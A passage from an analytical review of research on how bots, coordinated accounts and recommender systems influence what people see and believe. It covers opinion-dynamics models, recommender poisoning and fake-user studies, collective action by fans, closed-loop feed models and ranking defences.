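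This is the paper's best support for the claim that the recommender mattered, though the team does not make the comparison. It concerns direct influence, since a larger audience means more agents see the bot's own posts. It is also hard to reconcile with a feed that always picks the nearest opinion. Such a feed shows each account to about one reader per step, and would show the bot to even fewer once a group had moved towards 0. If the feed favoured distant opinions early on, the bot could have been the most distant account for many agents after the others had converged in the middle.

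### Bots that work through people alone

Pescetelli and colleagues also argue that direct exposure alone would be unlikely to shift the whole population, because one bot cannot reach everybody directly. That is true, but the bot's influence could have spread from person to person rather than through the recommender. In the averaging model, a bot that only Ana hears eventually brings all 99 people to its own opinion.

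Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, studied the peer route in a different kind of model. They placed 144 agents on a ring, linked each to its 12 nearest neighbours, and gave every agent three beliefs with three possible values each. At each step, one agent sends a belief to a neighbour, who adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two already have in common. One bot, whose beliefs never change, holds a belief that nobody else has at the start, so any agent that later holds it must have got it from the bot, directly or through others.

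The preference for like-minded senders represents both human habit and personalised feeds. The rule is fixed, so the bot cannot change it. The bot's belief still spread to most of the population in many runs, so a single stubborn account can persuade a majority without a recommender that learns.

Keijzer and Mäs focused mainly on a stranger result, that bots with more links and more messages spread their belief less. They varied both from 5% to 95%, with 25 runs for each combination. In a regression fitted to the outcomes, going from no links to links with everyone lowered the final share of believers by 19 percentage points, and going from no activity to constant activity lowered it by 23. They argue that a forceful bot converts its contacts so fast that their friends no longer have enough in common with them to keep listening, and the belief spreads no further. A quieter bot leaves its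 contacts similar enough to their friends to pass the belief on.

The paper's most dramatic numbers make the strongly linked bot's disadvantage look larger than it is. With the bot sending 15% of all messages, Keijzer and Mäs report that as its links grew from 5% of agents to 95%, adoption rose from 5% to 73% among linked agents and fell from 79% to 4% among the others. These look like shares of the whole population, because the paper also says that the bot persuaded a smaller proportion of its direct contacts as its links grew. When the bot is linked to 95% of agents, only 5% remain to be persuaded indirectly. Adding the two groups gives total adoption of 84% for the weakly linked bot and 77% for the strongly linked one, a modest disadvantage.

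The pattern held when agents sent messages to all their neighbours at once, and when Keijzer and Mäs rewired the ring or replaced it with a grid. It partly reversed when the bot's only contacts were the twelfth of agents with the fewest links. In that case, a more active bot did slightly better. Keijzer and Mäs call the effect "a largely untested hypothesis" outside simulations. For the 2022 study, the main implication is that a recommender that triples a bot's audience need not triple its influence, and under these rules might even reduce it.

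Bots can also change which opinions people voice. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) presents a model based on the spiral of silence, the theory that people keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority, which makes their side look even smaller. In a highly polarised network, bots that made up 2% to 4% of the participants were enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density. Those percentages are two to four times the bot's share in the 2022 simulation.

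A recommender learns only from what people do in public, so if one side stops posting, its opinions vanish from the training data even though nobody has changed their mind. The simulation by Pescetelli and colleagues does not model this silence, because all its agents express an opinion at every step.

### Whether small pushes add up in people

Tipping depends on the assumption that pushes accumulate. Two experiments from 2026 bear on it, both with chatbots in place of feeds.

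In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

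If people added up arguments as the simulated agents do, one might expect eight weeks of arguments to add up to more than 1 point. But the chatbot argued only when the policy came up naturally, which may have been seldom for many people, while a simulated agent sees a post on the disputed question at every step. The comparison therefore weakens the assumption but doesn't refute it.

A chatbot also differs from a feed in ways that could make it more or less influential. It is one voice in a private conversation that the user started, usually for some other purpose. A feed shows many people's opinions and signs of how others reacted, and it can change what a user's friends see at the same time. Hearing the same view from five neighbours may well persuade someone more than hearing it five times from one assistant. The experiment tests covert direct influence by a single source, but not the peer-relayed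 or model-mediated routes.

Persuasion can also wear off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far a conversation with an AI system moved people's attitudes, and contacted the same people again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The simulated agents keep every change in full until another post reverses it.

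Fading could stop the simulated group from tipping. Under a random feed, a small lean grows by about 12% per step. If agents also slipped back towards their starting opinions by more than that at each step, the lean would shrink, and the group would stay near the middle with a slight tilt towards the bot. The 10% pull in the averaging example had a similar effect. Whether a real group could tip depends on whether its members influence one another faster than the influence wears off. We can't determine this from the simulation, because a step in the model has no length in hours or days.

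In models without a learned recommender, one stubborn account can still tip a group if the members respond readily to one another and keep what they have taken in. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender probably helped by giving the bot a larger audience. Pescetelli and colleagues proposed that the bot also influences the group by changing what the recommender learns, but they did not isolate this effect, and a bot can change very little in a recommender that learns only one slope.

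## How far a few accounts can change what a recommender shows

Large platforms use recommenders that learn much more than the single slope in the 2022 simulation. Many of these estimate a position for each user and each item from all users' behaviour, so one account can make a particular post more likely to reach particular people.

### From one user's reactions to another's feed

Matrix factorisation is among the simplest methods of this kind. Netflix has used it for videos and Twitter for advertisements, as Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) note in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* It starts from a table $R$ with a row for every user and a column for every item. Each cell holds the number of times that user engaged with that item, and most cells hold zero. A program then searches for two much smaller tables, $P$ and $Q$, whose product comes as close as possible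 to $R$:

$$R \approx PQ^{\top}, \qquad \hat r_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i$$

The row $p_u$ is a short list of numbers that gives user $u$'s position, and $q_i$ does the same for item $i$. The recommender predicts the item's relevance to the user, $\hat r_{ui}$, by taking the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. It then ranks items by this score. The program uses the numbers that best reproduce the recorded behaviour, without anyone deciding in advance what the dimensions mean.

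Suppose the town's app uses two dimensions, one of which happens to track interest in local shops and the other interest in football. A new complaint about the street closure has reached ten residents, five at position (1, 0) and five at (0, 1), and one person in each group has reacted. Least squares places the complaint at (0.2, 0.2). Carla has not seen the complaint. She is at (1, 0), so its predicted relevance to her is 0.20.

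Now the bot reacts too. Its earlier reactions have put it at (1, 0), the same position as Carla. Two of the six accounts there have now reacted, so the complaint moves to (0.33, 0.2), and its predicted relevance to Carla rises to 0.33. For a football fan at (0, 1) it stays at 0.20. If a post needs a score of 0.25 to get into Carla's feed, the bot has put it there without any contact between them. (Full training would also adjust the users' positions, which this example holds fixed.)

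The bot has this much effect because few people have seen the post. If the complaint had already reached 500 residents at (1, 0) and drawn 100 reactions, one more reaction would have raised Carla's score only from 0.200 to 0.202. Training methods also tend to shrink estimates based on little data, which weakens the bot's effect on new posts.

### Politics without political data

The bot can influence Carla in this way only if its position is close to hers. On a political question, the recommender must therefore have learned something about politics.

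Faverjon and colleagues tested whether a recommender does this without being given any political information. They counted how often each of about 40,000 French Twitter users who followed politicians had shared links to each of 426,014 web domains, and trained a factorisation with 12 dimensions on those counts alone. On average, 35% of its top ten recommendations for a user were domains that the user had shared but the team had held back from training, against about 0.01% for random guesses.

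The team already had an estimate of each user's left-right position, based on which accounts the user followed and calibrated with survey data. Two of the 12 dimensions tracked this position, one picking out left-wing users and the other right-wing users. Averaged over the political scale, users' positions on these two dimensions differed from the overall mean by 0.94 and 0.59 standard deviations. The highest figures on any dimension were 0.45 for language, 0.16 for age and 0.14 for gender. An independent classification of French media outlets showed the same pattern, with left-wing outlets standing out on one dimension and right-wing outlets on the other.

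The recommender would therefore probably place a bot that shares one side's outlets near that side's users, and the bot's behaviour would have the most influence on what those users see. This is an inference, since the experiment contained no bots. The users studied also belonged to what the team calls the ideologically engaged core of the platform. Political leanings may be harder to detect in data from people who mostly share recipes and football results.

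Faverjon and colleagues then weakened the two political dimensions step by step until they had no effect. Recommendations for every group moved towards the political centre. They also became less diverse, because large mainstream outlets replaced partisan ones. The accuracy score fell by 0.02 for right-leaning users and by 0.11 for the far left. The average score was only 0.35 to begin with, so the far left may have lost about a third of its accurate recommendations, though the team calls these losses marginal. Weakening the political dimensions would presumably also make it harder for a bot to target one side, but nobody tested this.

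### One account's share of the data

How much one account can change depends partly on how much of the training data it supplies. If a platform has $N$ accounts and one of them is $a$ times as active as each of the others, that account's share is

$$\frac{a}{a + N - 1}$$

| Accounts | Activity of the bot relative to the others | Bot's share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 50 | 34% |
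| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

A single hyperactive account can supply a third of the data in a group of 100. Among a million accounts, one that is 1,000 times as active as everyone else supplies only about 0.1%. It would have to be about 10,000 times as active to reach the 1% that the bot had in the 2022 simulation.

A few people who supply most of the ratings can also have most of the influence on a recommender. In *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) combined the wine ratings of 14 professional critics and 120 amateurs. They simulated a nearest-neighbour recommender, which predicts how much a person will like a wine from the ratings of people with similar taste. The average critic had rated 53% of the wines and the average amateur under 5%, so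 the critics supplied about 57% of the ratings despite being a tenth of the raters. The team measured each person's influence by how often the recommender used their ratings to predict somebody else's, and how much weight it gave them. Critics averaged 5.54 on this measure and amateurs 0.47, which gives the critics about 58% of the total influence.

In this case, influence was almost exactly proportional to the amount of data contributed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a thesis that treats a recommender and its users as one mathematical system, similarly concludes that users affect one another's preferences through the recommender, and that heavier users affect others more.

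However, an account can have more influence on one topic than its share of all the data suggests. Suppose that only 2,000 of the million accounts react to posts about the street, once each, and that the bot reacts to those posts 1,000 times. The bot then supplies a third of the data on that topic. A platform could prevent this by limiting how much any one account counts.

### Coordinated accounts in a simulated feed

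A feed shows only the highest-ranked items, so a change in the data may have no effect until it moves an item high enough to be shown, and then the effect may be large. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) built a simulation to measure how much of a coordinated effort reaches other people's feeds.

The main experiments have 200 agents and 1,000 items, and run for 30 steps. Forty of the items are targets that coordinated accounts try to promote. At each step, the recommender gives every ordinary user a list of ten items. The starting data come from three public datasets of news clicks (MIND), film ratings (MovieLens) and music listening (LastFM).

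Li and colleagues compared paired runs, one with the coordinated accounts and one without. Their main measure is exposure, the share of places in ordinary users' lists that target items fill. Even a random ranking would give targets about 4% of the places, since 40 of the 1,000 items are targets. The team therefore subtracts the exposure in the run without the accounts and calls the difference lift. The table gives the average lift over ten pairs for the stronger of two coordinated strategies.

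| Ranking method | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Popularity | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Mixed score, including popularity and personal match | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.394 |

A lift of 0.47 means targets took nearly five extra places in every list of ten. Over the whole run, the coordinated accounts made 1,120 interactions and ordinary users' lists had at most 60,000 places, so each interaction produced up to 25 extra appearances of a target.

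The zeros in the top row follow from the design, because a random ranking does not use behaviour. They are still a useful check that nothing else in the simulation produces lift, and the 2022 simulation had no such control.

Popularity ranking is an extreme case. It scores items by how much attention they have received, so a target that overtakes the tenth most popular item enters everybody's list at once, and the reactions it gets there help keep it there. Li and colleagues hypothesize that music was the most exposed because people return to the same artists, whereas news quickly loses its relevance.

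The results for matrix factorisation depended on the version and the data. On the music data, a standard version had a lift of 0.26, while a version trained to rank chosen items above unchosen ones had a lift of 0.015. Both had little lift on news and films. We therefore can't tell much about how easily coordinated accounts can steer a platform just from knowing that it uses matrix factorisation.

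The weaker strategy spread its interactions more evenly over accounts and time, and produced less exposure. But it also made only 552 interactions, about half as many as the stronger one, so the comparison cannot show whether acting in unison helped.

### When small efforts fail

Li and colleagues separately tested LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, on film data. LightGCN represents users and items as a network, linking users to the items they have engaged with, and calculates the position of each user or item partly from those of its neighbours. The team promoted nine films (three obscure, three moderately popular and three popular) one at a time, using fake profiles at ratios from 5% to 30%.

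With a fake-profile ratio of up to 15%, lift was essentially zero for all nine films. At 20%, it averaged 0.002 or less. At 25%, it rose to about 0.035 in each popularity group and was positive in all 45 combinations of film and random seed. It was about the same at 30%. Fake profiles that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect at any ratio. These results don't establish 25% as a general threshold, because the experiment used five seeds, one way of building the profiles and one retraining schedule.

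The jump looks less modest given that a single target film can fill only one place in each list. If the lists had ten places, as in the main experiments, the highest possible lift was 0.1, so a lift of 0.035 means the film appeared in about a third of the lists. The 0.47 for music is not directly comparable because it came from 40 targets, which could fill entire lists.

A promoted item can rise far in a recommender's ranking without appearing in anyone's feed, so the change in rank alone doesn't show whether the promotion worked. In a test on a smaller film dataset with 5% fake profiles, the promoted film rose about 1,250 places but still reached no top-20 lists. The success rate for getting into the top 20 was about 5% with 10% fake profiles and 97% with 20%.

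When Li and colleagues increased the audience from 200 users to 500 and 1,000 but kept the coordinated effort fixed, lift on the music data declined under both popularity and mixed ranking, because the same number of interactions competed for more places. This fits the data-share calculation and suggests that a lone account on a large platform can do very little to the overall ranking. But Li and colleagues point out that large platforms are not safer if the people behind an effort add accounts as the audience grows.

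### Which ranking changes reduced exposure

The same simulation tested several defences that change the ranking scores. Penalising items whose interactions came in synchronised bursts reduced the targets' exposure in all six combinations of dataset and ranking method. In the weakest case, the lower end of the confidence interval was a reduction of about 8%.

Giving less weight to popularity had very uneven effects, since it also pushes down items that are popular for ordinary reasons. Making lists more diverse and penalising items with similar content both slightly increased the targets' exposure on average. These defences can remove a target's competitors without lowering the target's own score. A platform that diversifies its feeds for other reasons should not count on this to protect it from coordinated accounts.

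Penalties on items with low credibility, alone or combined with the other defences, produced the largest reductions, above 98% in several cases. However, these penalties used a risk score based on labels the simulation had given the targets in advance, which no real platform would have. The synchronisation penalty is more realistic because it relies on timing and account activity, which platforms can observe, but the team assumed that this signal contained no errors. In practice, fans of a band and people responding to an emergency also act in unison, so Li and colleagues recommend measures such as added friction or a closer check rather than automatic suppression.

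They also stress that exposure is not the same as persuasion. Their main measure counts places in lists, and a person can scroll past an item, dislike it or disbelieve it. The simulation also records clicks, likes, comments and shares, but these come from a formula that the team did not fit to human behaviour. As a check, they added a click model fitted to real news data. This raised the lift under mixed ranking from 0.085 to 0.102, although the model was only slightly better than chance at telling clicks from non-clicks. In another check, a small language model scored the items for some of the users over three steps. There was almost no lift, possibly because three steps were too few for the feedback to build up.

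*CoSimRec* shows only that coordinated accounts can change what other people see if the ranking rewards the signals those accounts produce. Concluding that those people then change their minds requires assumptions like those behind the 2022 simulation, and the evidence for this step is the weakest.

### Fake users at lower ratios

Other researchers have added fake users to sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, trained two such models on film ratings and on records of visits to places in New York and Tokyo. The number of fake users equalled 1% to 20% of the original number of users, and they chose random items, popular items, unpopular items or films of a single genre.

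The fake users hardly changed the accuracy of recommendations for real users, but they did change which items were recommended. About half of the recommended items were the same with and without the fake users on the film data, while the lists had almost nothing in common on the data about places. The lists did not move in the direction the fake users favoured, so these changes don't show that a few fake users can take over a feed. In one film dataset, popular items made up 5.73% of recommendations without fake users, 5.68% when the fake users favoured popular items and 5.45% when they favoured unpopular ones.

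The fake users changed the lists but did not direct them toward any particular outcome. Even the changes are hard to attribute to the fake users, because training a neural network twice on the same data can also produce different lists, and Betello does not report how large that difference is.

Fake data built to promote one item can work at much lower ratios. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes a method that put its target into 1.14% of top-20 lists produced by matrix factorisation when a set of Amazon book ratings contained 0.1% fake data, and into 0.38% when it contained 0.05%. The closest earlier method did not get its target into any list at either ratio.

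Part of the apparent contradiction between this result and the 25% that *CoSimRec* needed comes from how the two studies measured the effect. A book that appears in 1.14% of lists with 20 places fills about 0.06% of all the places, which would be a lift of 0.0006. Li and colleagues would have counted that as essentially zero. But 1.14% of a large shop's users is a lot of people, and a bookseller who wants more sales might be happy with that. The share of all places is more relevant to shifting the average opinion of a whole population. The two studies also used different recommenders and different kinds of fake data, which may contribute to the gap.

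Newer recommenders built on language models can use an item's description as well as records of behaviour. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), the promoted items appeared more often as fake users rose from 0.5% to 2% of the total, but they also appeared in some lists when there were no fake users. Unless a researcher compares against a paired run without the bot, they could mistake those recommendations for its effect.

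Fake activity is also difficult to undo afterwards. *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* (2026) finds that when fake purchases are mixed in with genuine ones, deleting the suspicious records damages valid sequences of behaviour around them. It proposes removing only the harmful part of those records' influence.

### Ordinary users who coordinate

People who know roughly how a recommender works can do all of this without software by agreeing to feed it the same signal, and some do. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 platform users, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

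*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies how fans could promote a new song by adding it to their playlists. The researchers took a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists. The fans controlled between 10 and 20,000 of the playlists, and each added the song once. The researchers then measured how often the model recommended the song for playlists outside the group.

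Amplification is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists that the fans control. An amplification of 1 would mean that the fans' influence was proportional to their share of the data, roughly as with the wine critics. Well-coordinated fans who controlled 0.025% of the playlists, or about 250, reached an amplification of up to 25, so the model recommended the song for up to about 0.6% of the test playlists. When fans controlled 2% of the playlists, amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for about a fifth of the test playlists.

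Coordination mattered most for small groups. When fans with 0.02% of the playlists put the song at random positions, the model never recommended it, whereas coordinated placement gave an amplification of 23. Larger groups needed less coordination, and fans with 0.2% of the playlists got an amplification of about 4 even with random placement. Recommendations for other songs stayed largely the same, and the song displaced songs by artists at all levels of popularity.

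These results show that accounts' influence can exceed their share of the training data, but the conditions were favourable. The song was new, so the training data contained no other evidence about it, and the model only had to predict which songs tend to go together. A political argument on a busy platform competes with many other posts on the same subject, and people have reasons to resist it.

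Fedorova and colleagues use a game-theoretic model of the same behaviour to explain why a recommender may ignore a minority's taste and how other users can change that. Like matrix factorisation, their recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of ratings, dropping any whose singular value is below a cutoff. Suppose nine readers each give the same obscure book a rating of 1 and like nothing else. Their pattern has a singular value of $\sqrt{9} = 3$. If the cutoff is 5, the recommender drops the pattern and offers these readers bestsellers they do not want.

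If $c$ mainstream readers now rate the same book at $\eta$, although they have no interest in it, the strength rises to roughly

$$\sqrt{9 + c\,\eta^2}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, it takes more than 64 helpers to get past 5. The exact condition includes a correction that makes this harder when the helpers share the same favourites. The helpers must also rate the book below their own favourites, or the recommender may start to offer it to them. When these conditions hold, the nine readers get their book and nobody else's recommendations get worse. A platform that measures success by engagement also gains, because the helpers engage more than they otherwise would, so it may have little reason to discourage them.

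The researchers tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, using a recommender they trained from a language model. It had to pick two of four books for each user. For each of ten little-known authors, they measured how often it recommended the author's books to test readers who had chosen them. Without coordination, the rate ranged from 7% to 58% across authors. After a simulated campaign, it ranged from 90% to 100%, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. But there were only 10 to 26 such readers per author, and the campaign involved 80% of the users whose choices included a bestseller. The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work too, but did not run any. They think one user acting alone is unlikely to change recommendations on a large scale, and leave the question of when bots could do so to future work.

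But one person may control many accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that someone with many playlists could use the fans' methods for their own ends. One person with 250 playlists would give the model the same training data as 250 fans, if the playlists looked equally genuine.

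## Models in which the feed and its users change each other

The studies of promoted songs, films and books treat people's tastes as fixed. On a real platform, the feed may change people's opinions, and the recommender then trains on their new reactions, which changes what it recommends next. This cycle is called a closed loop. It can occur without a bot, because the recommender is itself an automated agent that reaches every user. In many models, the recommender shifts opinions even though it is designed only to collect clicks.

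### One reader and two kinds of article

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reduced the loop to one reader and one news aggregator. The reader's opinion $x$ runs from -1 to 1, with 0 as undecided. Every article takes one side completely, so its position $p$ is either 1 or -1. After each article the reader follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with the article in the place of other people's opinions:

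$$x(t+1) = \alpha\,x(0) + \beta\,x(t) + \gamma\,p(t)$$

The weights add up to 1. They measure the pull of the starting opinion ($\alpha$), the current opinion ($\beta$) and the new article ($\gamma$). The reader clicks on the article with probability

$$\frac{1 + x\,p}{2}$$

An undecided reader clicks on half of the articles from each side. A reader with an opinion of 0.5 clicks on 75% of the articles that agree with them and 25% of the others.

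The aggregator first shows the reader one article from each side, in random order. From then on, it compares the share of each side's articles that the reader has clicked on. It shows an article from the side with the higher share with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and one from the other side with probability $\varepsilon$, which is 5% in most of the simulations.

Suppose Ana leans towards closing the main street, with an opinion of 0.30. Her weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, which Rossi and colleagues used in several simulations. Her first five articles might go like this:

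| Article | Side | Ana's opinion before | Chance of a click | Click? | Ana's opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For closure | 0.30 | 65% | Yes | 0.41 |
| 2 | Against | 0.41 | 30% | No | 0.18 |
| 3 | For closure | 0.18 | 59% | Yes | 0.32 |
| 4 | For closure | 0.32 | 66% | No | 0.42 |
| 5 | For closure | 0.42 | 71% | Yes | 0.49 |

If the aggregator keeps favouring articles for closure, Ana's opinion settles around

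$$\frac{\alpha\,x(0) + \gamma\,(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma} = \frac{0.045 + 0.135}{0.30} = 0.60$$

This is twice as far from the middle as she began. A feed that chose sides by coin toss would have brought her to about 0.15. If she had happened to ignore the first article and click on the second, the aggregator might have stuck with articles against closure, which would take her to about -0.30. With these weights, any reader who starts between -0.9 and 0.9 could end up with either kind of feed. Readers with stronger starting opinions get the feed that matches their views.

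In this model, Ana's clicks have no direct effect on her opinion, because she responds only to the headline, whether or not she reads the article. Rossi and colleagues chose this rule so that any lasting bias must come from the aggregator's choices. They consider the rule conservative, since a reader who learned only from the articles they clicked on would become even more biased.

Another assumption, that every article stands at one end of the scale, makes extreme outcomes more likely. Any feed that shows more articles from one side pulls the reader towards that end. An article mildly in favour of closure would suit Ana best, but the aggregator has none.

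### What randomness costs

A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the feed more random, which weakens its effect on opinions but also reduces clicks. The table applies the formulas of Rossi and colleagues to an undecided reader for whom $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are equal.

| Share of articles from the less-clicked side | Long-run shift in opinion | Long-run click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 70% |
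| 25% | 0.25 | 56% |
| 50% (coin toss) | 0 | 50% |

For this reader, the gain in click rate over a coin toss equals the square of the shift in opinion. Raising the random share from 5% to 25% therefore cuts the shift by 44% and the extra clicks by 69%. A company that cares only about clicks has a reason to keep the random share small.

All of the extra clicks in the table come from the change in the reader's opinion. As long as the reader stays at 0, they click on half of the articles, whichever ones the aggregator shows. Ana already has a view, and about a quarter of her extra clicks come from matching the opinion she would have held under a random feed. The rest come from moving her beyond that opinion. The aggregator does this without planning, by repeating the choices that got clicks, and which choices get clicks depends partly on what it showed before.

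### Individuals can move while the population stands still

If a thousand undecided readers each used this aggregator, about half would end up on each side. Almost all of them would have moved by about 0.45, but their average opinion would stay near 0, so a survey would have to report the whole distribution, not only the average, to show the split.

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, found a case where even the whole distribution of opinions stays the same. Their users follow the same opinion rule, but items can take any position on the scale, and the recommender earns a higher reward the closer an item is to the user's opinion. The recommender repeats the item that has earned the highest reward so far, except at fixed intervals, when it explores by trying a random item.

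Pagan and Lanzetti (2024) explain the idea with a simpler example in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, a summary for general readers. Suppose opinions are spread evenly between -1 and 1, and then every opinion changes sign, so someone at 0.8 moves to -0.8 and someone at -0.3 moves to 0.3. People move an average distance of 1, half the length of the scale, but the distribution does not change.

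They also cite the US presidential elections of 1960 and 1964. The Democrats won both, but between the two elections western states switched to them and southern states switched away. This example fits less well, because the Democratic share of the vote rose from about 50% to 61%.

The closed loop can have a similar result, although no recommender flips opinions like this. Suppose the recommender explores only once, at the start, and nothing keeps pulling users back to their starting opinions. Each user then receives one random item over and over and ends up agreeing with it. If the items have the same distribution as the starting opinions, so do the final opinions, but a typical user has moved as far as the distance between the starting opinions of two randomly chosen people.

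This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that nothing pulls users back towards their starting opinions. If the starting opinion keeps a third of the weight in the long run, the spread of opinions shrinks by about a quarter, which a survey could detect. In the team's simulations, the mismatch between individual and population effects faded as this pull grew. The second assumption is that the items don't lean to one side of users' starting opinions. When users started between 0 and 2 and the items centred on 0, the whole distribution moved towards 0.

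The amount of exploration, meaning how often the feed shows random items, also matters. If every item is random and a user's current opinion has a weight of 0.8, each user's opinion averages over many items, and the spread of opinions in the population falls to a third of the spread of the items. A survey would then show people converging on the centre.

In research on real feeds, repeated surveys of different people can therefore miss large individual changes. Following the same people over time would reveal those changes, but researchers would still need a comparison group, because people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the feed. If the individual changes have no common direction, the feed has affected many people without shifting the group's average opinion. In the first version of the 2022 bot simulation, individual differences were likewise far larger than the average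 shift.

### More stances and viral posts

The two-article model pushes people to the extremes, while a model with every possible stance can leave the population unchanged. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) simulated the cases in between, where short videos take a fixed number of stances, evenly spaced from -1 to 1. They gave 500 simulated users a feed of these videos for 1,000 steps and repeated each setting 50 times.

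Users like a video, dislike it or do neither. They watch more of it when its stance and their opinion are on the same side and both far from the middle. The longer they watch, the further their opinion moves towards the video's stance.

The recommender gives each stance a score $P$ for each user. One part of the score reflects how often this user has liked that stance and how long they watched it. The other part reflects its popularity, measured as its share of everybody's recent likes. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

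$$\Pr(\text{stance } j) = \frac{e^{sP_j}}{\sum_m e^{sP_m}}$$

The number $s$ sets how strongly the recommender favours high scores. If two stances score 0.8 and 0.6, the first is 1.5 times as likely to appear when $s = 2$, 4 times as likely when $s = 7$ and 55 times as likely when $s = 20$.

With 21 stances, a higher $s$ made populations that started near the middle more polarised, increasing the average distance from the mean opinion by about a third at the upper end of the range. Populations that started polarised became slightly less so. Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more vulnerable, though a polarised population also has less room to spread out on a scale with fixed ends.

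The number of stances mattered more. At $s = 7$, they found three patterns:

| Stances available | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| 2 (both extreme) | Both starting populations became highly polarised |
| 3 to 9 | Opinions gathered around one viral stance, and polarisation fell |
| 11 or more | Users mostly saw content close to their own views and changed little |

Adding a neutral option to the two extremes was therefore enough to reverse the result. This suggests that the extreme opinions in Rossi and colleagues' model are largely due to the lack of moderate articles. Davidson and Ye compare two stances to American politics and three or more to a multiparty system, but the comparison is weak because the stances in their model are those of videos, and even a two-party country has plenty of moderate content.

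Popularity had a similar effect. With 11 stances, polarisation rose when personal history had more than half of the weight in the score, and fell when popularity had more than half. The viral stance was usually neutral or close to it, as one would expect in a population whose opinions are balanced around 0, since a neutral video puts off the fewest people. In a population that leans to one side, the same mechanism might draw everyone towards a one-sided stance, which would reduce disagreement without making anyone more moderate.

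A single video can also change the users' opinions a lot. In the main simulations, a user at 0.5 who sees one video at 1 watches 92% of it and moves to 0.92. A neutral video would bring the same user down to 0.28. Davidson and Ye repeated the simulations with users who give much more weight to their starting opinions, and found the same patterns in a weaker form. There, the video at 1 moves the user from 0.5 to 0.59, which is still a lot for one video.

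The model contains no bots, but a bot could influence people who never meet it through the popularity score. A bot that liked the same stance at every step would add roughly 0.2% to that stance's share of the likes. With equal weight on popularity and personal history and $s = 7$, this would raise the odds that the stance appears in a given feed by less than 1%. The effect could grow if those extra appearances attract more likes, especially early. When the recommender used only data from the previous step, it settled on whichever stance got the most likes at the start.

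### When a stronger recommendation backfires

So far the recommender has had no opinion of its own to promote. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, study one that tries to bring a whole group to a target opinion of 1. At each step, people combine an average of their neighbours' opinions with their response to a recommendation $u$:

$$\psi(x,u) = u\,e^{-k(u-x)^2}$$

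The exponential term is close to 1 when the recommendation is near the person's opinion $x$ and close to 0 when it is far away. The number $k$ measures how quickly people lose interest as the distance grows.

Suppose everybody receives the same recommendation $u$ and holds the same opinion $x$. The group's opinion stays where it is if $x = \psi(x,u)$. One solution is always $x = u$, where the group has fully adopted the recommendation. With $k = 4$, this is the only solution when $u$ is below 0.7835. Above that threshold, two more solutions appear, and the lower of the two is stable, so a group near it stays there.

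At $u = 0.9$, the equation has stable resting points at 0.90 and about 0.05, and an unstable one at about 0.55. A united group that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.90, while one that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.05. A milder recommendation of 0.5 would keep the second group at 0.5. At $u = 1$, the lower resting point is about 0.02, so a stronger recommendation leaves the second group even further from the target.

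This result depends on the assumption that people who reject a recommendation drift towards neutrality. In the formula, $\psi$ goes to 0 when they reject it, which pulls their opinion towards 0 rather than leaving it unchanged. If people instead moved a fraction $e^{-k(u-x)^2}$ of the way towards the recommendation, a united group could come to rest only at $x = u$. Progress from far away would be very slow, but the recommendation would not backfire. Grünter and colleagues offer no evidence that people who dismiss a strong message do drift towards neutrality.

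Personal recommendations avoid the problem in their model. The best choice for each person is always somewhat ahead of their current opinion:

$$u = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{x}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{x^2}{4} + \frac{1}{2k}}\right\}$$

With $k = 4$, someone at 0 gets a recommendation of 0.35, and someone at 0.5 gets one of 0.68. Grünter and colleagues prove that this policy brings everybody to 1 from any starting point, and that choosing the best recommendation at each step gets them there fastest. If $k$ is uncertain, the recommender can use the highest plausible value. Its recommendations are then more cautious, and everybody still reaches 1, but more slowly. The policy requires each person's current opinion, which a real recommender can only estimate from behaviour.

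### Control over who hears whom

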